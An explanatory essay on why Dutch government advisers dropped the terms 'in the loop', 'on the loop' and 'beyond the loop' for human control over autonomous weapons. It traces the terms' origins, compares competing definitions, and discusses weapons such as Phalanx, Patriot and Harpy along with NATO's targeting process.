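# Why "in the loop", "on the loop" and "beyond the loop" were dropped as terms for human control over weapons

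## What the Dutch government's advisers dropped in 2021

Writers on military technology often describe human control over a weapon by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself, but a person supervises it and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and its counterpart for legal questions, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), had their own version of this vocabulary, which used "in the loop", "on the loop" and "beyond the loop". The last term meant that humans were excluded from the whole targeting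 process, including planning. In a report of 3 December 2021, the two bodies wrote that they no longer used these terms.

AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the English edition of the advice, drops the terms in two sentences of its introduction. The first names the terms and their purpose, which was to indicate how meaningful human control should be built into the use of semi-autonomous weapons. The second gives the only reason for dropping them, which is that they "have not proved helpful in the context of international efforts" to clarify concepts and regulation. The Dutch original, AIV and CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen*, differs slightly. It uses the verb *beleggen* for what should be done with human control, and in Dutch administrative prose that verb usually means assigning a task to a particular person or office. On that reading, the terms had served to show where control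 should be placed and who should hold it.

The AIV advises on foreign policy and defence, and its chair in 2021 was Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former Secretary General of NATO. The CAVV advises on international law, and its chair was the law professor Larissa van den Herik. A joint committee under Jan Broeks, a retired lieutenant general, prepared the report and consulted officials of the foreign and defence ministries, officers, engineers, academics and a representative of the peace organisation PAX. Neither body can bind the government. In its letter of reply to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), the cabinet accepted some recommendations in full and others only in part.

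AIV and CAVV had already advised on the subject in 2015. In the foreword to that report, they wrote that the ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence had approached them that April, when weapons that select targets and apply lethal force without human action no longer seemed a distant fantasy. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), the two ministers who replied, treated the advice as support for existing policy and an addition to it. Because technology is hard to predict, the Dutch government later promised parliament that it would look at the advice again in 2020, five years after publication. It sent a new request on 30 June 2020 with nine questions. These included questions about the latest international developments, the concepts in use, the agreements states had reached, military strategy, arms control, government control over technology and the risk of terrorist groups using such weapons.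 According to the official summary, AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the government needed the update partly for an international review conference at the end of 2021.

The remit covered concepts, but the change of terms was a small part of the answer. The advisers said the most important difference from 2015 was their call for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. They kept the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon system and still treated meaningful human control as the key principle. They replaced the three terms with a wider view of autonomy, based on a scale of five levels. The chapter still uses the word "loop", but for a machine's own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which AIV and CAVV call an "OODA loop".

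The advisers described only a change in their own usage. They reported no decision by the United Nations, or by the states that negotiate on these weapons in Geneva, to retire the terms, and none of their ten recommendations asks the Dutch government or anyone else to stop using them. They gave a reason for the change but did not argue for it or cite an example, such as a meeting where the terms had caused trouble, a state that had misread them or a draft that had failed because of them.

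AIV and CAVV come closest to giving a reason elsewhere in the report, where they call the international debate a "semantic Gordian knot" in which a wide variety of definitions produces confusion. They add that compromise on concepts is almost impossible because governments approach human control from different starting points: some treat it as an ethical matter, others mainly as a legal one, and others look only at military operations. This may well be right, but the same problem would affect any shared term, including the ones the advisers kept, so it does not explain what was wrong with these three. Readers can only infer the advisers' reasons from the wider debate among lawyers, engineers, soldiers and diplomats.

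### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Definitions differ in detail, and the one AIV and CAVV kept from 2015 adds that the targets match criteria set in advance, that a human decided to deploy the weapon, and that nobody can stop the attack after launch. Selecting a target and applying force to it are the weapon's critical functions. An aircraft that navigates or refuels by itself is not an autonomous weapon for that reason alone, since neither task determines whom or what it attacks. The advisers therefore object to calling the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, a "killer robot", since its operators control it remotely and can make adjustments at any time.

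The advisers place semi-autonomous weapons between simple automatic weapons and fully autonomous ones, and their statement about the loop terms refers to this middle category. They take the idea from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry. A semi-autonomous weapon can determine whether a situation fits its programmed criteria, but it cannot rewrite those criteria or initiate lethal force without human intervention. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages specific targets with no human involvement.

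Even careful writers can struggle to apply the distinction between fully and semi-autonomous weapons consistently. The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun that supports soldiers in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It can spot an intruder, issue a spoken warning, recognise raised hands as surrender and otherwise open fire with a machine gun that has a range of up to 800 metres. AIV and CAVV present it in one place as a well-known example of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which they take to mean a fully autonomous weapon used to kill, but in their list of terms they call it "semi-autonomous". The label matters because they wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones.

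The law that governs attacks in war is international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict. It contains no explicit prohibition of autonomous weapons, but three of its rules bear on every attack, whatever the weapon:

- Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
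- Precaution requires the attacker to take care, in planning and in carrying out the attack, to spare civilians as far as possible.

These rules appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law, so they also apply in civil wars and other conflicts that are not between states. Applying them takes judgement about the circumstances. A gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea raises few of the questions that an equally autonomous weapon would raise in a city, where fighters move among civilians and the scene can change after the weapon is activated but before it first fires. The Dutch government stresses that the duties fall on the person who plans, decides on or carries out an attack.

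Whether the law requires a human to make these judgements is disputed. AIV and CAVV hold that fully autonomous weapons cannot weigh humanity against military necessity, that algorithms are unlikely to be able to do so in future, and that existing law therefore already prohibits such weapons. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2021 that complying with humanitarian law requires value judgements that nobody may delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance.

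The Dutch advisers proposed meaningful human control as the standard for keeping weapons within these rules. Under this standard, the people who decide on a weapon's use must have sufficient and effective control over it, and must understand the weapon's information and the setting well enough to make an informed decision about whether the use is lawful. The three loop terms had been used to describe what the standard required of a given weapon. States have never agreed on what the standard requires, and the Dutch government accepted it as a basis for regulation but declined in 2022 to adopt any specific definition.

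### The talks in Geneva

The "international efforts" in the advisers' one-sentence reason are probably the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. States attach separate protocols to the treaty, each banning or restricting a kind of weapon, and the Dutch advisers wanted one on autonomous weapons. The treaty's member states have discussed the subject since 2014, and since 2017 have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them. (AIV and CAVV date the group's meetings to 2013, but Bruun and the Dutch government both give the later years.) The group's first task was to agree on possible recommendations about lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 the member states widened that task to clarifying, and possibly developing, the rules that apply. That year the group also produced eleven guiding principles,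 including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. AIV and CAVV thought the principles too broad to serve as rules.

The GGE decides by consensus, so each delegation in effect holds a veto over every phrase. Between August and December 2021 the group met for twenty days, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the treaty's five-yearly review conference. The Dutch report is dated the second day of the group's last session. By the end of that session, on 8 December, the delegations had agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that they had considered various proposals and reached no consensus. The more substantial passages appeared only in a summary in the chairperson's name, which carries less weight. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle. Sixteen states,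 including the Netherlands, complained in a joint statement that those who use a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom". The review conference then gave the group a further mandate, with ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty.

In such negotiations, a term that sorts weapons can become the line between lawful and banned, so states argue over terms with their own arsenals in mind. In 2021 the group's chair, following a French and German proposal, suggested prohibiting "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that anyone could regulate by levels of autonomy. India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which would limit what the group could discuss, whereas most states wanted to drop it. A majority asked for human "control", but Canada, Israel and the United States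 were among those who blocked the word. The Dutch government said that too narrow a definition of the banned class could leave the ban with little effect, while too wide a definition could catch the Patriot air defence system and Goalkeeper, the rapid-fire gun that protects Dutch frigates, both of which it considers important to national security. It also corrected its advisers, noting that "lethal autonomous weapon system" does not necessarily mean a fully autonomous weapon in international discussion. The peace organisation PAX had earlier objected in *Killer robots* (2016), its response to the cabinet's reply to the first Dutch advice, that the cabinet's definition was so broad as to be meaningless. The loop terms could have been used to separate lawful weapons from banned ones, just as "fully" and "partially" were in the chair's proposal. If a protocol had permitted weapons with a human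 on the loop and banned those without one, the legality of a gun like Goalkeeper would have depended on whether a sailor watching it counted as able to intervene.

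## Where "in", "on" and "out of the loop" came from

### The engineer's loop and the pilot's loop

The loop began as a diagram in control engineering. A control loop has a sensor that measures something, a controller that compares the measurement with a desired value, and an actuator that acts on the difference. In a heating system, the sensor is a thermometer, the controller is a thermostat and the actuator is a boiler. The loop is closed because heat from the boiler changes the next reading on the thermometer. A person can also do the controller's job. An engineer would count a helmsman who watches the compass and turns the wheel as part of the loop.

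The American engineer Thomas Sheridan studied loops that contain people. His *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls. They then modelled the whole closed loop of communication, decision and control, including the human operator, and finally turned to computers that help the operator decide. For these engineers, a human in the loop was one component among others, and the phrase described how a system worked without setting a standard for how it should work.

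Computers made the human's place harder to describe. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, including how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation. Murky water, clumsy mechanical arms and delayed signals made direct control difficult. The alternative was supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer runs itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. For example, the operator of an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could program it to take a nut off a bolt, then start the routine with a button. The computer turned the nut, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated the cycle until the nut came free. The operator had no part in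 that fast inner loop, but could stop it or take back the controls at any moment.

Sheridan and Verplank also ranked the possible divisions of labour between person and computer on a ten-level scale, which later writers on automation widely copied. At the lowest level the person makes all the decisions, and at the next few the computer lists options or recommends one. At level five the computer acts if the person approves. At level six it gives the person time to stop the action, and at level seven it acts first and reports afterwards. At level ten the computer determines both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The three loop terms for weapons are much coarser. Levels one to five would all count as having a human in the loop, level six is close to a human on the loop, and from level seven up the human is increasingly out of the loop.

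Supervisory jobs were already spreading through ordinary workplaces. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation had created more and more jobs over the previous fifteen years that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Military officers had a different loop in mind. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop" that the Dutch advisers still mentioned in 2021. A pilot observes an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing and what that means for him, decides on a manoeuvre and carries it out, which changes what both pilots observe next. In Boyd's account, the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.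 Boyd's cycle is also a feedback loop, but its central step is a decision by someone who is fighting. Asking whether a human is "in" this loop means asking who decides, and each step that waits for a human slows the cycle.

The two ideas met in the US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009) records that Michael Donley, the service's civilian head, and General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, approved the plan on 23 June that year. The Air Force expected that by 2047 technology would cut the time needed to complete the OODA loop to micro- or nanoseconds, far too fast for a person to take part in each step. It predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", watching how machines carried out some of the decisions. This is the much-cited shift from "in" to "on", and the loop was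 Boyd's. Elsewhere in the plan, the Air Force used "man on the loop" to explain the engineers' term "supervisory control". The phrase seems to have been military shorthand for the engineers' supervisor, although it may well be older than the plan.

The Air Force was making a forecast and had not decided to field such weapons. It wrote that political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions about letting a machine make lethal decisions. It also expected that humans would still be able to override a system, or change its level of autonomy, during a mission. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014, but by then opponents of autonomous weapons had taken up the plan's language. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (November 2012) quotes the sentence about moving from "in" to "on" as evidence that the US military planned to give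 its weapons more autonomy.

### Three sets of definitions

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued for banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It divided robotic weapons into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, a division it described as already common. On 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose definitions describe three parallel classes without using the word "loop".

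*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) brought the two vocabularies together. Scharre and Horowitz wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Paul Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive. They complained that "autonomy" could refer to three separate things: the relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision automated. The loop terms concern only the first. A toaster and a landmine both use very simple switches and both have humans out of the loop once activated, but the decisions they automate carry very different risks. Scharre and Horowitz therefore qualified each loop term with the phrase "for selecting and engaging specific targets".

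| | Human Rights Watch, November 2012 | Directive 3000.09, November 2012 | Scharre and Horowitz, February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" | "Semi-autonomous": after activation, meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups "selected by a human operator" | Weapons that use autonomy to engage individual targets, or specific groups of them, "that a human has decided are to be engaged" |
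| On the loop | Robots that can do both "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions" | "Human-supervised autonomous": operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Weapons that select and engage targets no human has decided on, while humans can monitor them and halt them if necessary |
| Out of the loop | Robots that can do both "without any human input or interaction" | "Autonomous": once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator"; includes the supervised class | Weapons that select and engage targets no human has decided on, while humans cannot monitor and halt them |

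The three columns differ on what the human in the loop has to do. On the most natural reading of Human Rights Watch's definition, the robot selects the target and the person gives the command to fire. In the directive and in Scharre and Horowitz, the person selects the target. The Department of Defense reduced this difference by defining "target selection" as the determination that a particular target or group of targets is to be attacked. Under that definition, a computer may find, identify, track and rank the possible targets, and an operator who then approves one has "selected" it.

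As a result, "in the loop" covers two different jobs. A soldier may study a scene, pick out a vehicle and fire at it, or may sit in front of a screen until a machine proposes a target and then press a button. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, works in the second way, as Human Rights Watch describes it. A split second after detecting a rocket, it sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide at once whether to fire. Sheridan and Verplank's scale had separate levels for choosing an action and approving a computer's choice, but the loop terms merged them. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, an article about Scharre and Horowitz's paper, shows how easily readers could confuse the two. Its example of a human in the loop is a missile that identifies targets but requests approval before firing, while the paper's own examples are mostly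 missiles, bombs and torpedoes that people launch at targets they have already chosen.

The definitions also set different tests for the human on the loop. Under the directive, the design must let operators step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Scharre and Horowitz ask only that humans can monitor the weapon and halt it, and they concede that in a fast engagement the first mistaken shot may come before anyone can react. Human Rights Watch went further and used "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons with a human out of the loop and for those with a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that they were "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons". To support this, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

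One concern for Human Rights Watch was swarms of small aircraft. In tests in August 2012, a single operator with a laptop and a military radio commanded a swarm, and was nominally on the loop. Human Rights Watch reported that many experts doubted whether one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft, and concluded that a swarm could in practice operate with nobody in or on the loop. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly reasoned that a supervisor who could not keep up with the machine, or could not see the information behind its choices, was in fact out of the loop.

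These differences change which weapons count as autonomous. The Department of Defense classifies a supervised weapon as autonomous however good the supervision is, while Human Rights Watch classifies it as fully autonomous only when the supervision is poor. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and its operator and still classify the weapon differently.

### Sorting real weapons

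A guided missile is the easiest case in the scheme, but it also shows that "loop" has two meanings. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see. A computer presents a contact, usually from radar, and the pilot decides whether to fire based on its altitude, speed, response to an electronic identification signal and the wider situation. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch, while others fly to a point in space and then switch on a seeker, which searches for anything that matches its parameters. With the second kind, the pilot must time and aim the shot so that the intended aircraft is the only one in the seeker's view. After launch, the pilot cannot control the missile or call it back.

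To an engineer, the missile's guidance system is a closed loop of seeker, computer and fins, with no human in it. Scharre and Horowitz nevertheless put the pilot in the loop, because he decided which aircraft to attack. The directive likewise classes such a missile as semi-autonomous, provided that its users follow tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. The classification therefore depends on both the missile's design and how people use it.

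Some critics objected that a seeker which finds its target after launch has itself "selected" that target. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, by that reasoning, autonomous weapons would be about seventy years old. The German navy's Wren torpedo of the Second World War, for example, ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to find the noise of a ship's propeller and steer towards it. Scharre and Horowitz were assuming that the new category should leave out familiar weapons, which is part of what the critics disputed. Their stronger argument is that a homing missile or torpedo has so little time and so narrow a field of view that it would be wasted unless the person launching it knew what it was meant to hit.

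Patriot, a land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, changes category depending on its mode. Its radar finds and tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies each track from flight behaviour and identification signals, and a crew in a control station oversees the launch of interceptors. In a semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise an engagement, which puts them in the loop. In automatic mode, the system engages tracks that meet preset criteria unless the crew stops it, which puts them on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz list Patriot under "on the loop", but it would be more exact to label each mode separately. The Dutch advisers had similar trouble classifying the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun. Human Rights Watch found that it could not fire without a human command, but also cited an engineering journal's report that it had an automatic mode.

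Close-in guns leave less time for a human to approve each shot. Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, is a last defence against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. It searches for incoming objects, evaluates the threat, tracks the target, fires 20-millimetre rounds at a rate of 3,000 to 4,500 a minute, and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Goalkeeper, its Dutch counterpart, does much the same with a 30-millimetre gun. An anti-ship missile may leave only seconds to respond, so the crew makes its main choices beforehand, deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode and under what criteria. The crew then watches the gun and can switch it off.

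Scharre and Horowitz place all weapons of this kind on the loop, and they counted at least thirty countries that had them or were developing them. They stress that armed forces had used them narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them. The weapons fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people on the ground. Supervisors were on site, so they could physically disable a gun if its software failed or an enemy hacked it.

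Human Rights Watch called Phalanx and similar weapons "automatic" and said that technically they fell short of full autonomy, whereas in the Pentagon's terms Phalanx is a human-supervised autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch took its distinction from Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield. In Sharkey's usage, an automatic robot carries out a programmed sequence in a structured environment, like an arm that paints cars, while an autonomous robot copes with an open and changing environment. The two organisations agreed here about what the sailor at the console could do, but disagreed about how complicated a machine's surroundings have to be before it counts as autonomous, a question the loop terms do not cover.

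The Israeli Harpy is the clearest example of a weapon with humans out of the loop. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area in search of something to attack. Its operators launch it towards a region where they expect enemy radars. When it detects a radar signal that meets its criteria, it dives into the source and explodes. The operators know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one.

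Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy, a loitering munition, with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A loitering munition's sensor need be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, and the important difference is endurance. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM covers up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. That is too short for a useful search, so whoever fires a HARM must already have a particular radar in mind. Scharre and Horowitz therefore consider the HARM's user in the loop and the Harpy's user out of it. The line between the two weapons depends on fuel, speed and search area, so a designer who gradually extended a missile's flight time would at some point cross it.

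Human Rights Watch again disagreed. It described how the Harpy flies autonomously to its patrol area, detects hostile radar signals and destroys the target, but listed the weapon among "precursors" over which humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force. It did not explain how a person who does not know the target controls that decision. The human decision may be the launch itself, which belongs to what Heyns called the "wider loop" of human choices around the weapon. Human Rights Watch did, however, report Sharkey's criticism that the Harpy cannot distinguish an air-defence radar from a radar that an enemy has placed on a school.

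The loop terms were most useful for discussing drones, which dominated public argument at the time. The American Predator and Reaper had nobody on board, often flew with their pilots on the other side of the world, and appeared in many discussions of killer robots. Human Rights Watch and Scharre and Horowitz, who differed on much else, both said that a person decided whether these aircraft fired. Phalanx, by contrast, sat on a ship full of sailors and could pick its own targets. Whether a weapon has a crew on board is therefore a poor guide to who chooses its targets, and the loop terms gave officials, campaigners and journalists a short way to ask who makes that choice. Scharre and Horowitz also offered the names "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons, which would have drawn the same distinction without referring to a loop.

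## The narrow loop, the wider loop and "beyond the loop"

Whoever launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will destroy, but does choose the area it searches and the kind of radar it looks for. "Out of the loop" describes only the first of these facts. In their October 2015 report, AIV and CAVV wanted to account for both. They adopted the three usual categories from Scharre and Horowitz, then pointed out that "loop" can refer to two different processes.

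The narrow loop is the selection and engagement of a specific target by an activated weapon. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, decide what to attack, choose a weapon, plan the mission and consider the possible harm to civilians. The phrase "wider loop" came from Heyns, and the Dutch advisers made it more specific by including NATO's targeting procedure in it. In their terms, the Harpy's operators are outside the narrow loop but play a decisive part in the wider one.

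AIV and CAVV defined an autonomous weapon by the narrow loop alone. Of the three categories, only weapons with humans out of the loop meet their definition. Goalkeeper and Patriot do not, because their crews can still intervene. The Dutch definition therefore covered very few existing weapons. The advisers' main example was the Harpy. They said sensor-fused weapons and the Brimstone anti-armour missile share most of its characteristics.

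The Dutch advisers borrowed their wording of "in the loop" from Scharre and Horowitz but made it looser, replacing specific groups of targets with "specific types of targets" that a human has selected. The Harpy attacks a type of target that a human has selected, so on a literal reading it belongs in the first category as well as the last. The advisers cannot have meant this, since they use the Harpy to illustrate the last category. But the slip is easy to make for anyone who regards choosing a type of target as a human selection, and much of the advisers' argument depends on that view.

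### Human decisions in NATO's targeting process

The advisers relied on the work of Mark Roorda, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, to describe what the wider loop contains. In *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), Roorda objects to describing weapons as "man out of the loop" because the phrase draws attention to the machine and away from the person who decides to use it. He would also stop calling weapons "autonomous". He was in close contact with the advisers, and he thanks Terry Gill, a member of the Dutch committee, and Merel Ekelhof, a doctoral researcher who attended its meetings as an observer, for their comments.

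Before NATO's targeting cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, sets the goals of the operation and approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces, military supplies or electric power. The officer in charge of the campaign, the Joint Force Commander, must go back to the Council for permission to attack anything outside those sets. As Roorda describes it, the cycle then has six phases, and people make decisions in every one:

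1. Analysing the commander's goals. Staff translate the goals into tasks and physical effects, and consider for the first time where violence might be needed. They may plan to "destroy" or "neutralise" only military objectives, whereas they may also plan to "inform" civilians.
2. Developing targets. Analysts study the enemy, decide which targets would best serve the goals and gather intelligence on them. Staff check each target against the law, the rules of engagement and the quality of the intelligence, then nominate and rank the ones that pass.
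3. Analysing capabilities. Staff compare the available weapons, including any that work without direct human input. They reject a weapon for a given target if it cannot achieve the desired effect or if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians.
4. Assigning capabilities. The commander matches weapons to targets and can impose limits on the unit that will carry out the attack, which may be strict if he doubts that the unit can keep within the law unaided.
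5. Planning and executing the mission. The unit repeats the first four steps in finer detail, looking at such things as the time of day, the daily movements of civilians, the direction of attack and the way a munition fragments. A commander approves the use of a particular weapon, and someone activates it.
6. Assessing the results. Staff establish what the attack achieved, what harm it did to civilians and whether the forces obeyed the law, and they make recommendations for later operations.

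AIV and CAVV add a table showing which legal rules matter most in each phase. Distinction matters most in the second phase, when staff also list embassies, hospitals and other places that nobody may strike. Proportionality matters most in the fourth and fifth, when they estimate civilian harm in detail. An autonomous weapon begins to act by itself only in the fifth phase, after activation. In practice, staffs carry out some phases at the same time and return to earlier ones when circumstances change.

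From this, Roorda concludes that humanitarian law requires the effects of people's decisions to attack to comply with the rules. It does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. A weapon that can do neither may therefore be lawful in many situations, provided that humans decide when and how to use it in the conditions of the moment. This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon is unlawful merely because it cannot apply the law by itself, but it leaves open how much a commander must know before releasing the weapon.

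Roorda's own account of targets makes that harder to answer. In deliberate targeting, staff have developed a specific target in advance, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place. In dynamic targeting, they have approved only a set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and one of them turns up during the operation. People must then collect more data and nominate that target before anyone engages it. Most of the radars that a Harpy hunts are of this second sort, but nobody collects the extra data or approves the individual radar. A match by the weapon's sensor replaces that human step. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*, an account of a session on targeting practice, records that Ekelhof presented the six phases as NATO's deliberate targeting cycle. The phases fairly represent how much human thought precedes an attack on a bridge, but they overstate how much of it concerns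 the particular radar that a loitering weapon finds.

### Beyond the wider loop

AIV and CAVV also wanted a term for a weapon that would exclude people from the targeting process altogether, leaving humans "beyond the wider loop". For this they cited "Machines with Guns", an article by Sean Welsh published in April 2015 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The advisers called such a weapon "fully autonomous" and recommended that governments distinguish it strictly from an autonomous weapon, in whose use humans still play a crucial role.

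The Harpy puts humans out of the loop because they cannot choose the individual radar or stop the attack. To put them beyond the wider loop, a machine would have to set the military objective, decide that destroying radars would serve it, choose the time and place, and launch itself. No such weapon existed in 2015. The advisers thought it unlikely that anyone would develop one within the next few decades, and they could not see why a state would want to. Scharre made a similar point on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He said that robots that launch other robots on their own are science fiction for now, and that a human is always involved at some level, though the level changes.

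Despite this large difference, the two terms are easy to confuse. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, a different article from Welsh's, reports a warning by Roger Carr of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems against machines that decide "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". This is close to what the Dutch advisers meant by "beyond the wider loop". The article next discusses humans "in, on and off the lethal loop", and suggests that Taranis, an experimental stealth aircraft, could evolve into an "off the loop" weapon. A reader could easily conclude that "off the loop" refers to the machines Carr described.

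The advisers added to the confusion in 2021 when they dropped the word "wider" from their own term, leaving "beyond the loop", which looks like a synonym for "out of the loop". The three terms they gave up that year do not include "out of the loop" itself, although in 2015 it was the only one of the usual categories that matched their definition of an autonomous weapon. Read strictly, none of the three covers the Harpy.

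Even in its full form, the term was less clear than it looks, because AIV and CAVV described the fully autonomous weapon in two ways. In one description, the machine carries out the entire targeting process, from setting the objective to choosing the time and place of attack. In the other, it learns or invents its own rules and attacks targets that no human has programmed or anticipated. A weapon can fit the second description without fitting the first. For example, a commander might launch a learning weapon over a chosen area for one hour, during which it extends its own list of targets. Humans are in the wider loop, because a human chose the objective, the place and the time, but the commander cannot predict what the weapon will attack. AIV and CAVV write that meaningful human control ceases to exist when people can no longer predict a weapon's behaviour, so by their own account being in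 the wider loop is not enough for control.

### Why a weapon outside the narrow loop might still be under control

The wider loop supports the main conclusion of the 2015 report, which is that armed forces can use autonomous weapons and keep meaningful human control over them. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument of AIV and CAVV is roughly this:

1. An autonomous weapon attacks only targets that match criteria humans have set.
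2. Humans also decide in what area it operates and for how long.
3. The decisive choice to use force therefore comes earlier than with other weapons, when people decide to deploy and activate this one.
4. People who make that choice with sufficient knowledge of the target, the weapon and the setting have meaningful control over the resulting attack.
5. So a weapon can be outside the narrow loop and still be under meaningful human control.

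The advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects only targets matching "predefined criteria", which made their premise about criteria true by definition. They also claimed that the weapon "does not make any decisions", although they had written a few lines earlier that it "decides which specific target" to engage. This inconsistency matters little because their argument depends only on the claim that people drew up the stored profile, whether or not matching a signal to that profile counts as a decision.

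The premise about area and duration is also true of the Harpy, but it can mislead. Article 36, the British organisation that did most to promote the idea of meaningful human control, points out in *Targeting people* (2019) that planners of such attacks do not fix the specific time and place at which the weapon applies force. Sensors and stored target profiles carry out the human decision instead. A commander has very nearly chosen the time and place if he confines the weapon to one square kilometre for five minutes, but has chosen very little if he allows it a whole province for three hours.

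A rifleman or a fighter pilot makes the final choice just before firing. With an autonomous weapon, AIV and CAVV write, that choice is implicit in the earlier decision to deploy and activate it. They hold the commander who deploys the weapon responsible, and potentially the soldier who activates it. They therefore reject Human Rights Watch's view that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap, with nobody answerable for unlawful deaths.

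Their case for this is strongest in national law. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander can be guilty of a war crime if he knowingly accepts a substantial risk that his actions will result in one, for instance by using a weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for or by giving it to badly trained operators. The advisers concede that, on the prevailing reading, the statute of the International Criminal Court does not cover this kind of recklessness, which would leave a gap in international criminal law. They answer that every national legal system has some version of the rule. Even if that is so, the commander's responsibility would depend heavily on whether his own country's courts were willing to convict him.

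Most of the weight falls on the claim that sufficient knowledge at activation amounts to control. The advisers supported it with three components of meaningful human control, taken from a second paper that Horowitz and Scharre had published in March 2015:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful.
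- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

AIV and CAVV say that an operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, definitely does not have meaningful control. That operator would be in the loop on most definitions, while an informed commander who launches a Harpy would be out of it. By the advisers' standard, the commander can therefore have more control than the operator, which is the reverse of what the loop terms suggest.

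In another respect the components are lenient, since none of them requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants a ban, had asked for that ability, along with full awareness of the target area and of any changes since the attack was planned. The advisers replied that soldiers have done without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that the ability to redirect or abort a shot is a recent luxury. They also disagreed with Article 36, which had asked for human control over every individual attack. They thought the whole targeting process should be evaluated instead.

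### A Harpy over the sea and over a town

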